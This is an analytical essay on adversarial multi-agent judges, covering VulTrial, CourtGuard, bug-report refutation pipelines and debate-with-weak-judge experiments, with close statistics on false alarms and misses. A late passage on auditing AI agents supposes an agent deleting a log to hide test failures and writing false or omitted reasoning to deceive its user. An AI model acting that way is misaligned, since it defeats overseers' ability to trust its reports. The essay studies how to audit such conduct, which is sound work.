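*Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) describes VulTrial, a system that looks for security vulnerabilities by staging a trial with four roles. The accuser, a "security researcher", is prompted to list every potential vulnerability in a function, with a reason and a likely impact for each. The defense, a "code author", must answer each allegation as if before a panel of experts, in a tone that is "respectful, authoritative, and confident". It may refute the allegation or accept it and propose a fix.

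A moderator then writes a neutral summary of both sides. A review board reads the code, the arguments and the summary, and rules on each allegation. VulTrial flags the function if the board finds at least one allegation valid, rates it highly severe and recommends fixing it immediately.

In one trial, the accuser alleged that a function failed to check for negative index values, which an attacker could use to read arbitrary data, and that it mishandled certain data types. The defense accepted the first allegation but refuted the second, pointing out that the code already handled unsupported types safely. The board upheld the first allegation. It agreed with the defense about how the existing code handled data types, but ruled the second allegation "partially valid" because it was worried about future changes.

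Because one valid allegation is enough to flag a function, the defense must defeat every allegation to clear it. When the agents ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, the accuser made about four allegations per function. Suppose a safe function faces four, and the defense defeats each one 85% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the defense defeats all four only about 52% of the time (0.85⁴), and the board flags the function in the other 48% of cases. An auditor could limit the accuser to its strongest allegation, at the risk of missing a weaker one that is true.

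### Four outcomes and two error rates

The test set came from PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions. The test set has 435 pairs, each with a vulnerable function and a safe one that share at least 80% of their text. A detector that reacts to the general look of risky code will give both functions the same verdict, so the pairs test whether a detector has found the actual flaw.

Each pair has four possible outcomes. In the best version of VulTrial, the verdicts were right for both functions in 96 pairs. The board flagged both functions in 154 pairs and neither in 134. In the remaining 51 it got them the wrong way round, flagging the safe function and clearing the vulnerable one. Two additions turn these counts into error rates:

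vulnerable functions flagged = 96 + 154 = 250 of 435, or 57.5%

safe functions flagged = 154 + 51 = 205 of 435, or 47.1%.

The gap between the two rates is 10.3 percentage points. It equals the share of pairs that were right minus the share that were reversed, because the 154 pairs with two flags cancel out.

Widyasari and colleagues use the share of fully correct pairs as their main score, which is 22.1% for VulTrial. This score can mislead because a detector that flagged functions by coin toss would get both right in 25% of pairs, more than VulTrial did. It would also reverse 25% of pairs, so the gap between the two would be zero. A detector that flags almost everything or almost nothing can therefore raise its main score just by flagging closer to half of the functions.

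With GPT-3.5, the older of the two models in the study, a single model got 6.2% of pairs right and VulTrial got 15.6%, an improvement of about 150%. But the gap between the flag rates for vulnerable and safe functions only grew from 0.7 to 1.4 points. The single model flagged about 11% of vulnerable functions and 10% of safe ones, while VulTrial flagged 24.8% and 23.5%. Both models in the study are now several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence of what a current model would achieve. The more lasting result is the ablation, in which Widyasari and colleagues removed one role at a time.

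### The trial without its defense

The table gives flag rates calculated from the published outcomes. All the results are from GPT-4o, and the moderator had extra training in all but the first three rows.

| Version | Vulnerable functions flagged (of 435) | Safe functions flagged (of 435) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no trial | 83 (19.1%) | 72 (16.6%) | 2.5 |
| Full trial, no extra training | 260 (59.8%) | 229 (52.6%) | 7.1 |
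| Full trial, trained defense | 91 (20.9%) | 69 (15.9%) | 5.1 |
| Full trial, trained moderator | 250 (57.5%) | 205 (47.1%) | 10.3 |
| Same, without the defense | 340 (78.2%) | 320 (73.6%) | 4.6 |
| Same, without defense or moderator | 332 (76.3%) | 309 (71.0%) | 5.3 |
| Same, with three rounds of argument | 275 (63.2%) | 244 (56.1%) | 7.1 |

With a defense, the board flagged 205 safe functions instead of 320, or 36% fewer false alarms. It also caught 26% fewer vulnerable functions, 250 instead of 340, so the share it missed rose from 21.8% to 42.5%. The defense passes the earlier test, though not by much, because a (36%) is larger than b (26%). If only 1% of functions were vulnerable, precision would rise from 1.1% to 1.2%.

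A stricter judge might have achieved most of this without a defense. A standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough estimate. Suppose the judge forms some degree of suspicion about each function, and that these suspicions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for vulnerable functions and one for safe ones. The distance between the curves is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

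where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the area below it. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′.

Without the defense, d′ is 0.78 − 0.63 = 0.15. If the judge became strict enough to catch only 57.5% of the vulnerable functions (z = 0.19), z for the safe functions would be 0.19 − 0.15 = 0.04, and the judge would flag 51.6% of them, or about 225. With a defense, the judge flagged 205. By this estimate, strictness alone would have removed about 95 of the 115 false alarms, and the defense's arguments account for the other 20.

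Those 20 could be partly luck. The gap grew by 5.7 points when the defense was present, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 13 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Both runs used the same pairs, so the true interval may be narrower. The defense probably helped the board tell vulnerable functions from safe ones, but its main effect was to make the board flag fewer of both.

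The defense's concessions were almost worthless as evidence. In one version, Widyasari and colleagues removed the moderator and the board and flagged a function whenever the defense accepted at least one allegation. This flagged 95.6% of the vulnerable functions and 96.8% of the safe ones. The defense nearly always accepted one of several confident accusations, even when the code was safe. An auditor who allows a defense to concede should check the concession like any other claim.

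### Training the defense to refute

Developers could try to fix this by training a better defense. Widyasari and colleagues did so with examples from 50 pairs of functions. They told GPT-4o whether each function was vulnerable, described the known flaw, and had it write the author's replies to match the facts. They then removed this information from the prompts and trained the defense to produce the same replies.

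The original defense accepted two allegations for every one it refuted, while the trained version refuted four for every one it accepted. The trained defense cleared 70% of the false alarms, reducing them from 229 to 69, but it also cleared 65% of the true ones, reducing them from 260 to 91. This left 79% of the vulnerable functions unflagged.

This is very close to a pure threshold shift. Before training, d′ was 0.18. A judge with the same d′ that became strict enough to catch only 91 vulnerable functions would raise about 70 false alarms. The trial with the trained defense raised 69. The training replies came from a model that had the answers. The trained defense could copy how often that model refuted an allegation, but it didn't have the answers behind the refutations. A developer could easily make the same mistake by training an audit defense on acquittals based on information the defense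 won't have.

Training the neutral moderator worked better. Its summaries became about 16% shorter, and false alarms fell by 24 while true alarms fell by only 10. Widyasari and colleagues think the shorter summaries helped the board find the main points. But the board may also have responded partly to how much space each side received, because the side with the shorter summary lost. The summary of the accuser's case had shrunk by 21% where the trained moderator led the board to clear a safe function correctly, and the summary of the defense's case had shrunk by 19% where it led the board to catch a vulnerable one.

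Removing the moderator seems to have hurt performance more than removing any other single role. The number of fully correct pairs fell from 96 to 32 without the moderator, compared with 63 without the defense. But the four published figures for the version without a moderator are identical, to the second decimal place, to those for a version in which the accuser, defense and moderator all had extra training, so one set is probably a copying error. In the trials without a defense, removing the moderator as well made almost no difference.

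More argument did not help either. Over three rounds, the accuser often withdrew allegations that the defense had disputed, and the average number of allegations per function fell from 4.2 to 3.4. The defense accepted a growing share of those that remained, from 1.7 for every one it refuted in the first round to three in the third. The board then flagged more functions of both kinds, probably because the accuser had dropped its disputed claims and kept those the defense had already conceded, which looked to the board like agreement.

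### CourtGuard and the written rules

*CourtGuard* applies the same idea to replies that chatbots have already given, often in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its agents argue about written policies. Before the trial, a search program uses the user's request and the chatbot's reply to find the three most relevant passages in OpenAI's usage policies and a five-page summary of a safety standard from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

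The accuser then argues that the reply violates the policies or would help someone cause harm. The defense responds, and by default each side speaks twice. The judge scores the policy violation and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each. A total of 2 or 3 means the reply is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe. If the reply contains an explicit refusal, the system skips the trial and labels the reply safe.

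The defense can cite an exemption for research or education, or point out that the reply omits a step an attacker would need. The judge's instructions limit the first argument by specifying that labels like "hypothetical" and "educational" do not make harmful content safe.

Other parts of the argument are harder for the judge to check. For example, the prompts encourage both sides to estimate what percentage of a wrongdoer's effort the reply would save. Saving more than 60% counts as a high threat and less than 30% as a low one. The policy passages contain no such measurements, so if one debater claims 25% and the other claims 65%, both figures are the model's guesses.

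The main error count pools eight datasets containing 817 unsafe replies and 968 safe ones. The table shows the results when all the agents ran on Meta's Llama-70B. The single judge reasons step by step before deciding. In the voting panel, several agents vote without taking sides.

| Procedure | False alarms (of 968) | Misses (of 817) | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 107 | 160 | 6.8% |
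| Voting panel | 72 | 184 | 9.5% |
| CourtGuard, one round | 52 | 230 | 11.9% |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | 62 | 197 | 10.7% |

Compared with the single judge, CourtGuard with two rounds cleared 42% of the false alarms and lost under 6% of the true ones. On the simple test of a and b, it did far better than VulTrial. But it made 259 errors in total, compared with 267 for the single judge and 256 for the voting panel, so the procedures differ mostly in the kind of error they make.

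The bell-curve estimate also helps to separate strictness from skill here. If the single judge became strict enough to miss 197 unsafe replies, it would still raise about 81 false alarms, compared with CourtGuard's 62. A stricter threshold can therefore account for 26 of the 45 false alarms that CourtGuard avoided, and the other 19 suggest that CourtGuard is better at telling safe replies from unsafe ones. The voting panel would raise about 65 at the same strictness, so with this model a designated defense added little that a panel of neutral voters could not.

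The results were somewhat better with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from OpenAI. The single judge raised 159 false alarms and missed 133 unsafe replies, while CourtGuard with two rounds raised 145 and missed 113. Both kinds of error fell, so the improvement did not come only from a change in the threshold for flagging a reply.

With both models, CourtGuard's second round caught more unsafe replies and raised more false alarms. VulTrial's extra rounds had the same effect, although in CourtGuard the defense speaks last in every round. Anyone who adds rounds to let the defense answer more fully should check whether the judge becomes harsher instead.

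### Argument or policy?

CourtGuard's advantage over a single judge may come more from the policies than from the argument between its agents. Its agents could quote the policies, while the single judge and the voting panel had to rely on the ideas of harm they had learned in training. The experiments varied which policies the agents could read and how many rounds they argued, but none removed only the defense.

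Changing the policies had a large effect. When the agents on Llama-70B had only the MLCommons summary, they raised 53 false alarms and missed 293 unsafe replies. Adding OpenAI's policies cut the misses to 197 and raised the false alarms only to 62. This increased d′, a measure of how well the trial separated safe replies from unsafe ones, from 1.96 to 2.23. The trial with only the MLCommons summary did worse than a single judge that reasoned through each case with no policy and no opponent, which had a d′ of 2.08.

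A second test gave a similar result. Three people labeled 850 replies from nine collections, most of them made with jailbreak methods, using the MLCommons policy as their standard. *CourtGuard* with Llama-70B made 71 errors (29 false alarms and 42 missed unsafe replies), while the single judge made 196 (106 false alarms and 90 misses). GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a single model that OpenAI built to apply whatever policy a developer gives it, made 69 errors (35 false alarms and 34 misses) without arguments for either side.

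The same happened when the researchers swapped in Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and tested 100 edits. CourtGuard and the policy-reading model both got 90% right, and GPT-OSS-20B on its own got 86%. But on the eight pooled datasets, the policy-reading model raised 80 false alarms and missed 258 unsafe replies, more on both counts than CourtGuard with Llama-70B. The two systems run on different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the trial.

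The labels in the pooled datasets are also imperfect. One chatbot reply labeled safe explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. CourtGuard flagged it for presenting false medical information as fact. This counts as a false alarm, though most people would probably agree with the flag. When there are only a few dozen false alarms, a handful of such cases could change how two procedures compare.

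For audits of AI agents, these results suggest giving the judge the relevant rules before adding a defense. A judge who knows a coding agent's permissions, the developer's instructions and the project's policy on deleting files may be able to settle many flags without any argument. If adding a defense then clears more false alarms, it is easier to credit the defense with the improvement.

### Later trials and their rivals

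Other systems with similar roles have followed, though their headline results often combine misses and false alarms. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses small models in all the roles and has a critic and a defender argue over whether a jailbreak succeeded. On a benchmark of 11,100 examples, the debate system agreed with human labels more often than comparable single judges did. One of the models did best with three rounds of debate. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of content moderation, reports that a design with a prosecutor, defender and judge reduces hallucinations and improves decisions on ambiguous material. Agreement and decision quality can both improve while misses rise, particularly if most items are harmless.

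In code security, *AEGIS* (2026) comes closer to testing opposed argument. It gathers evidence about where a vulnerability might be, has agents argue both sides, and then has another agent audit the reasoning. Removing the two-sided argument hurt performance more than any other change to the reasoning stage. Without the final audit, the system caught more vulnerable functions but raised even more false alarms. This suggests that checking the verdict can matter, as well as having a defense before it.

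Liu and Widyasari have also developed VulTrial into a practical tool in which assistants search the rest of the codebase for evidence while the four agents argue. The defense agent in the original version saw only one function, so it could not check whether, for example, another part of the program had already rejected negative numbers.

However, extra context does not always help agents tell vulnerable code from fixed code. *MultiVer* (2026) uses a group of agents, none of which defends the code, and gives them examples of code similar to the function under review. Adding these examples lowered the share of vulnerable Python functions flagged from 92.0% to 82.7% and the share of fixed ones flagged from 94.1% to 85.0%, so true and false alarms fell by almost the same proportion.

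A system's severity rule, such as VulTrial's requirement that a flaw be severe enough to fix immediately, can have the same effect. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated code review, stresses that "a critic can be tuned to any recall by blocking more", where recall is the share of true cases the critic catches. The study reports its own auditor's recall of 30.0% only alongside its false-positive rate of 16.0%.

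Systems that test specific claims against the code have larger reported gains than the mock trials. *VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents form hypotheses about a vulnerability and then try to validate them. On PrimeVul and another dataset, this reduced the false-positive rate by 36% relative to recent systems based on language models. Average accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points, so the reduction was not offset by an equal rise in misses. For comparison, adding the defense to VulTrial raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.2%.

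*VulnSAGE* (2026) starts, much like an audit with too many flags, with a list of reports from static analyzers, programs that scan code for flaws without running it and often raise false alarms. It rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. In the earlier notation, a is 92% and b is at most 6%. Its verdicts improve the ratio of true to false alarms by a factor of about 11, whereas VulTrial's defense improved it by a factor of 1.15. Method alone does not explain this difference, because the two systems worked on different material and VulTrial's near-identical pairs are unusually hard.

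VulnSAGE judges reports of software defects without an advocate for either side. It narrows the program to the relevant parts, decides which facts to admit, and then reaches a verdict. If the admitted facts support neither side, it calls the report uncertain. On 48 reports about libtiff, a library for image files, the full system wrongly upheld four false alarms and kept four of the five real defects. Without the step that admits facts, it upheld 14 false alarms but kept all five real defects. On a second set of 27 reports, it rejected one real defect with that step and three without it. Across three sets of real programs, running the code reproduced 25 of the 35 defects that VulnSAGE kept.

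## Agents told to refute bug reports

Software security has become the main field for testing agents that argue against accusations. AI systems now produce more bug reports than volunteers can comfortably check, and running the code can often settle whether a reported flaw exists. An agent told to refute such a report acts as a defense, but it defends code rather than an agent's conduct.

### Too many reports

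curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, began paying outsiders for security reports in April 2019. The program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the maintainers had to debunk or downgrade at least 19 reports for each real one. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, put much of the blame on reports that people had generated with AI. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he announced that the rewards would end on January 31, 2026.

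HackerOne, which hosts bug bounty programs, paused its Internet Bug Bounty for open-source software on March 27, 2026. HackerOne (2026) explained that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, and did not complain of false reports. At its competitor Bugcrowd, submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

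By April, the share of reports to curl that were confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, while the number of reports had doubled, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically disappeared and that many reports now came with working demonstrations of the flaw. The systems described below therefore grew out of a problem that has since partly eased, at least for curl.

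### Refute-or-Promote, stage by stage

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day campaign in which one person directed AI agents to look for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. Some agents searched for candidate defects, each of which had to pass four stages, A to D, before a human reviewed it and reported it to the maintainers.

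In Stage A, one agent, the accuser, works out how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Two others are told to refute the candidate, for example by showing that an attacker cannot reach the faulty code. Their only task is refutation, whereas the defense in VulTrial could accept an allegation and propose a fix. They see only the claim, not the accuser's reasoning, so that the accuser's framing doesn't sway them. The candidate survives if the accuser's argument is plausible and neither of the other agents finds a refutation grounded in the code.

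This rule favors the defense because one successful refutation is enough to reject a candidate flaw. If each of the two agents wrongly refutes 10% of real flaws, and they err independently, only 81% of real flaws survive (0.9²). More agents of the same kind would reject more false candidates, but also more real flaws.

Stage B has two accusers and three refuters, and gives them different amounts of information. One refuter reads everything the earlier agents produced, another sees only the claim, and the third, running on a stronger model, gets a selective summary. Agarwal treats disagreement from an agent that knows only the claim as a more valuable signal than agreement among agents that have read the same material.

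In Stage C, agents test the flaw by building a demonstration and running it, on rented cloud machines if necessary. A candidate with strong arguments but no test result may move on with a warning, though nothing goes to the maintainers without confirmation. Refuting agents also review the severity score at this stage, and they lowered it in eight of nine cases.

In Stage D, a critic from another model family receives a short summary and examines the finding from scratch. Most of the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Agarwal used OpenAI's Codex as the critic, hoping it would not share their blind spots. The critic rejected about five candidates that had passed the earlier stages. In the campaign on libfuse, a library for building file systems, it also found mistakes in three of 19 fixes that the Claude agents had approved.

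The pipeline rejected about 135 of about 171 candidate security bugs, or 79%, and about 36 survived. Stage A rejected roughly 63% of the candidates that entered it, and Stage B rejected 42% of the rest. Together, these two stages account for nearly all of the rejections. The figures are rough because Agarwal sorted the candidates into stages afterward and the procedure changed during the campaign. In the two campaigns that used the settled procedure, the agents rejected 25 of 30 candidates.

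A bug report can survive refutation without being a confirmed vulnerability. The results include four entries in CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities, and eight security fixes that maintainers accepted without a CVE entry. Agarwal's headline total of more than 36 outcomes is a separate count that also includes over 20 defects in written standards and three compiler bugs.

The kill rate alone is also weak evidence of skill. Comparing the share of false alarms cleared (a) with the share of true ones cleared (b) requires knowing how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real. Agarwal did not measure this, and did not remove any stage to see how much it contributed.

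### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

The empirical test became mandatory after an earlier failure. Agarwal had set more than 80 agents to work on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and they reported a "Bleichenbacher padding oracle" in the library's code for handling encrypted messages.

The sender of such a message encrypts the content with a fresh key, then pads that key to a fixed pattern and encrypts it too, so that only the recipient can recover it. In a Bleichenbacher attack, an attacker who has intercepted the message sends the recipient's software many altered versions of the encrypted key and watches the responses. If the responses reveal which versions decrypt to something with valid padding, the attacker can gradually work out the original key. Software that reveals this is called a padding oracle.

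The agents reasoned that valid padding leads the software to extract the real key, so it would respond differently than it does to invalid padding. This is true of the original message. But an altered message that happens to have valid padding produces a wrong key, which then fails the integrity check on the content. Invalid padding ends in the same failure, so the attacker cannot tell valid padding from invalid padding.

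None of the reviewers noticed the mistake. According to Agarwal's summary, all of the 80-odd agents endorsed the reported flaw, including adversarial reviewers. The detailed account describes only ten agents dedicated to this finding, including an arbiter running on a stronger model. They confirmed it unanimously and rated its severity at 5.9 out of 10. Then another agent, starting with no knowledge of the discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which showed that the flaw was not real.

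If ten reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of making a mistake, all ten would be wrong about six times in a million. In this case, all ten relied on the same false assumption, so the tenth endorsement added almost no evidence beyond the first. Agarwal partly blames a habit carried over from the work on the C++ standard, where agents can only reason from the text. With OpenSSL, they could have run the code from the beginning.

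Unanimous refutation can be just as wrong. In lcms2, a library that manages colors in images, one reported bug involved a number that could grow too large for the memory set aside for it. The refuting agents all voted to drop the report, arguing that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes and had no plausible way to deliver one. Nobody had tested the claim about file size. After a human overrode the verdict, an agent with a different task searched the possible values of the dimensions used to calculate the number and found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered the flaw, which now has a CVE entry.

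Tests can also mislead. In the campaign on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a program written to demonstrate a leak detected a value it had computed itself, and so appeared to confirm a flaw. Agarwal's rules now require a test to measure the target's behavior rather than the test's own side effects.

### What happens without the checker

Unlike Agarwal, Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, measured the effect of a checking stage by removing it and comparing the results. The system is an AI agent that attacks a website to find its weaknesses. Before a finding enters the report, a second model, the verifier, compares it with the recorded evidence, and fixed rules then enforce the verdict. The verifier has no assigned side, so it is closer to a neutral reviewer than to a defender.

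In a pilot with 15 runs, every run with the full system scored higher than every run without the verifier, which seemed to show a clear benefit. Moutesidis then had a language model try to refute this result. Its objection was that two groups of three runs separate completely one time in ten by chance, and the pilot's five versions of the system allowed ten such comparisons, so chance alone would produce one complete separation on average. This refutation is useful because a reader can check it with a little arithmetic.

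Moutesidis preregistered the next study, fixing its measures and statistical tests before the first run. The system attacked Juice Shop, a web shop deliberately built with security holes for training, in ten runs with the checking stage and ten without it. With the stage, the system suppressed a median of two findings per run before reporting, and without it none. Median precision was 0.471 with the stage and 0.353 without it. If the stage had no effect, a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time.

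The two groups still overlapped, as the worst run with the stage had a precision of 0.294 and the best run without it had 0.476. In the median run with the stage, more than half of the reported findings were false.

A second preregistered study, with 40 runs on Juice Shop and another practice target, separated the effect of the verifier from that of the fixed rules. The precision figures below come from Juice Shop alone, because nearly every finding on the other target was true. The other columns combine data from both targets.

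| Version | Median precision | True findings kept | False findings suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.400 | 96.2% | 1.7% |
| Fixed rules only | 0.312 | 100% | 0% |
| Verifier only | 0.444 | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| Both | 0.500 | 93.8% | 22.6% |

The verifier's verdicts removed 29 findings over the 40 runs. A simpler filter that ran in every version removed the other five, and the fixed rules under test removed none. The filter also wrongly marked five genuine findings as false during the study, and the verifier restored three of them. Without a verifier, the system had no way to correct such mistakes.

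With both parts in place, the stage rejected 22.6% of false findings (a) and 6.2% of true ones (b). This improved the ratio of true to false findings by a factor of about 1.2, close to the 1.15 from VulTrial's defense. The stage rejected true findings less often than that defense did, but it let through more than three quarters of the false ones.

The system lost few true findings, but still too many to meet the standard Moutesidis had set in advance. To pass this noninferiority test, it had to show with 95% confidence that it kept at least 90% of the true findings. It kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but with so few cases the lower limit of the confidence interval was 87.5%. It would have passed if it had lost three true findings instead of five. In one of the five, the agent had taken over another user's account, but privacy software had blacked out the part of the record that identified the account,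 so the verifier could not find the exact quotation it required as proof.

A model from the same family as the agents judged which findings were true, and all the figures for precision and true findings depend on its judgments. A human check was still pending. The count of suppressed findings does not depend on these judgments, so the evidence that the verifier changes what the system reports is stronger than the evidence that it improves the report.

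### Attacking instead of arguing

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) replaced the argument with an attempted attack. After a first model flags a piece of code, a second one plays an attacker with a web browser and no administrator password. It must write out each step of an attack and note what blocks it. It must also try several approaches, because agents that tried only one often missed real flaws. An attack that harms only the attacker's own data does not count.

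On eight open-source projects, this stage kept 190 of 376 flagged pieces of code. OpenAnt then wrote exploits for all 190 and ran them in isolated containers, where 144 worked. For OpenSSL, three of 28 flags remained after the imagined attack, and one remained after the real attack.

The 144 working exploits are strong evidence that most of the surviving flags were true. OpenAnt did not run exploits for the 186 flags that the imagined attacker had dismissed, so the results don't show whether those were true. A failed exploit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Of the 46 findings that OpenAnt could not reproduce, it labeled only 13 "not reproduced"; the others mostly ended in inconclusive results or errors in the test itself. Korda and Evron caution that some may be real flaws that need a more complicated setup.

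Other researchers also use argument to filter findings and a test to confirm them. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had 24 combinations of models and tools search a real codebase. Each model then rechecked its own findings in a new session. They warn that this recheck can throw out true findings, and they require a working demonstration before reporting anything to maintainers.

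### When the judge can only read

A judge who cannot run a test must decide how much to trust each side's claims about the code. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this with pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul. They gave models notes that appeared to come from a program analyzer, some of which were false. The false notes described either the repaired function as lacking a safety check it had (a false alarm) or the vulnerable function as having a check it lacked (a false assurance).

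False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. False assurances, however, lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points for one model, compared with true notes about the same operations, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others.

This is a serious problem for an audit with a defense, because a defense mostly produces assurances. A judge with the same weakness would accept the defender's claims without examining them as it would the accuser's. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Liu and Gao got better results by checking each note against the code in a separate step and then showing the model which notes had failed. For one model, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without reducing it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large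 and could have been due to chance.

### What a test cannot settle

Even in security, a test can show that a flaw exists without showing whether it matters. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent the curl project 45 vulnerability reports, with programs to reproduce the flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs". Three were not bugs, and one had the issue backward, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

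Denying that there was any problem would have been correct for four of the 45 reports, and admitting a problem but denying that it was a vulnerability would have been correct for 36. Whether the second defense succeeds depends on what curl's maintainers count as a vulnerability, which they had recently narrowed. They now dismiss some unlikely problems that they would once have counted as minor vulnerabilities.

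Tests can settle only some of the questions in an audit of an AI agent. In the case of the deleted log, someone can run the build tool to see whether it writes a new log each time, and rerun the project's tests to see whether they fail. The judge will then know if the defense is wrong about either, whatever the agents have argued. But an agent that deleted the log to hide the failures would leave the same files behind as one that was only tidying up, so no test on the files can show why the agent deleted it.

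In the work on the C++ standard, Agarwal's agents had no program to run, and several of them confirmed a defect in the text that turned out to be a deliberate choice. The refuting agents cleared the text by finding the only record of that choice, a list of changes between two drafts of a proposal. The people who wrote the list had no reason to mislead a later reader. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to that list is often the reasoning it wrote down before it acted, and an agent that meant to deceive its user may have left that reasoning out or written something false.

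## Whether human and AI judges decide better after hearing both sides

If nobody can run a test, the verdict depends on how the judge evaluates the arguments. Several experiments have measured how well judges do this by giving them questions with known answers and comparing their verdicts with and without an opposing side. Debate made some judges considerably more accurate, made no difference to others and may have misled a few.

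Most of the experiments used programming problems, puzzles or questions about science, so their terms need some translation before they apply to an audit.

### Adding a critic to a one-sided case

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a weak model can tell when a stronger model's answer is wrong. The stronger model, acting as the proposer, solves either a programming problem or a logic puzzle about patterns in grids. The same model, acting separately as the critic, reads the answer and either agrees or disagrees with it. Both then argue their positions, and the weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison procedure, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its answer unopposed.

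The proposer corresponds to the defense in an audit, since both argue that nothing is wrong, and the critic corresponds to the accuser. Consultancy therefore has a defense but no accuser. Elasky and colleagues call it a false positive when the judge endorses a wrong answer. In an audit, this would be a miss, because the judge would have cleared a harmful action. They call it a false negative when the judge rejects a correct answer, which in an audit would be a false alarm.

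Their main score is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines precision, the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, with recall, the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies. A judge cannot score well by always giving the same verdict. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

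Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added three pairings on math problems, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. The table gives the scores from the update.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Answer and its defense (consultancy) | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
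|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
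| Math | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On the math problems, all three judges scored 7 to 11 points lower after hearing the proposer defend its answer than after seeing the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues found from the transcripts that the one-sided defense led judges to agree with wrong answers. For gpt-oss on math, debate beat consultancy only by undoing this damage, since the judge scored no higher after a debate than with no arguments. A fair test of a defense therefore needs a judge who hears no arguments, as well as one who hears only one side.

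In the three pairings that improved in the original study, adding a critic cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct answers stayed roughly flat. The judges had therefore become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more reluctant to endorse answers. On code, adding a second proposer to argue for the answer did not produce the same improvement, so the benefit came from the opposition rather than the extra argument.

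Unlike the other two judges, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct answers when it saw them alone. Its largest change after debate was to accept more of them, which in an audit would mean clearing false alarms.

A reader of the update objected that judges score higher on macro-F1 when their verdicts are more evenly split, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing gives 50% on this measure however strict the judge is. Debate raised balanced accuracy by 5.8 to 14.3 points in the five pairings that had improved, with no clear change in the other three. Plain accuracy rose less, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

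These results are good evidence that a defense should have an opponent. They are weaker evidence for adding a defense to an audit, because an audit starts with an accusation and lacks someone to argue that nothing is wrong. By symmetry, a good defense should mostly reduce false alarms, but the experiment did not test this.

### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues found that the pairings that improved were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

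Using a stronger model as the critic did not always help the judge. gpt-oss-120B solves more programming problems than gpt-oss-20B, but it was slightly worse at recognizing correct answers than the smaller model judging alone. In the weaker Qwen pairing, the critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. In the pairings that improved, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of it, as if they had adopted its assessment.

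To see whether judges checked claims, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the three successful pairings did so in 78% to 100% of these cases. The smaller gpt-oss model did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. It summarized the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. Qwen3-4B also checked less with a critic.

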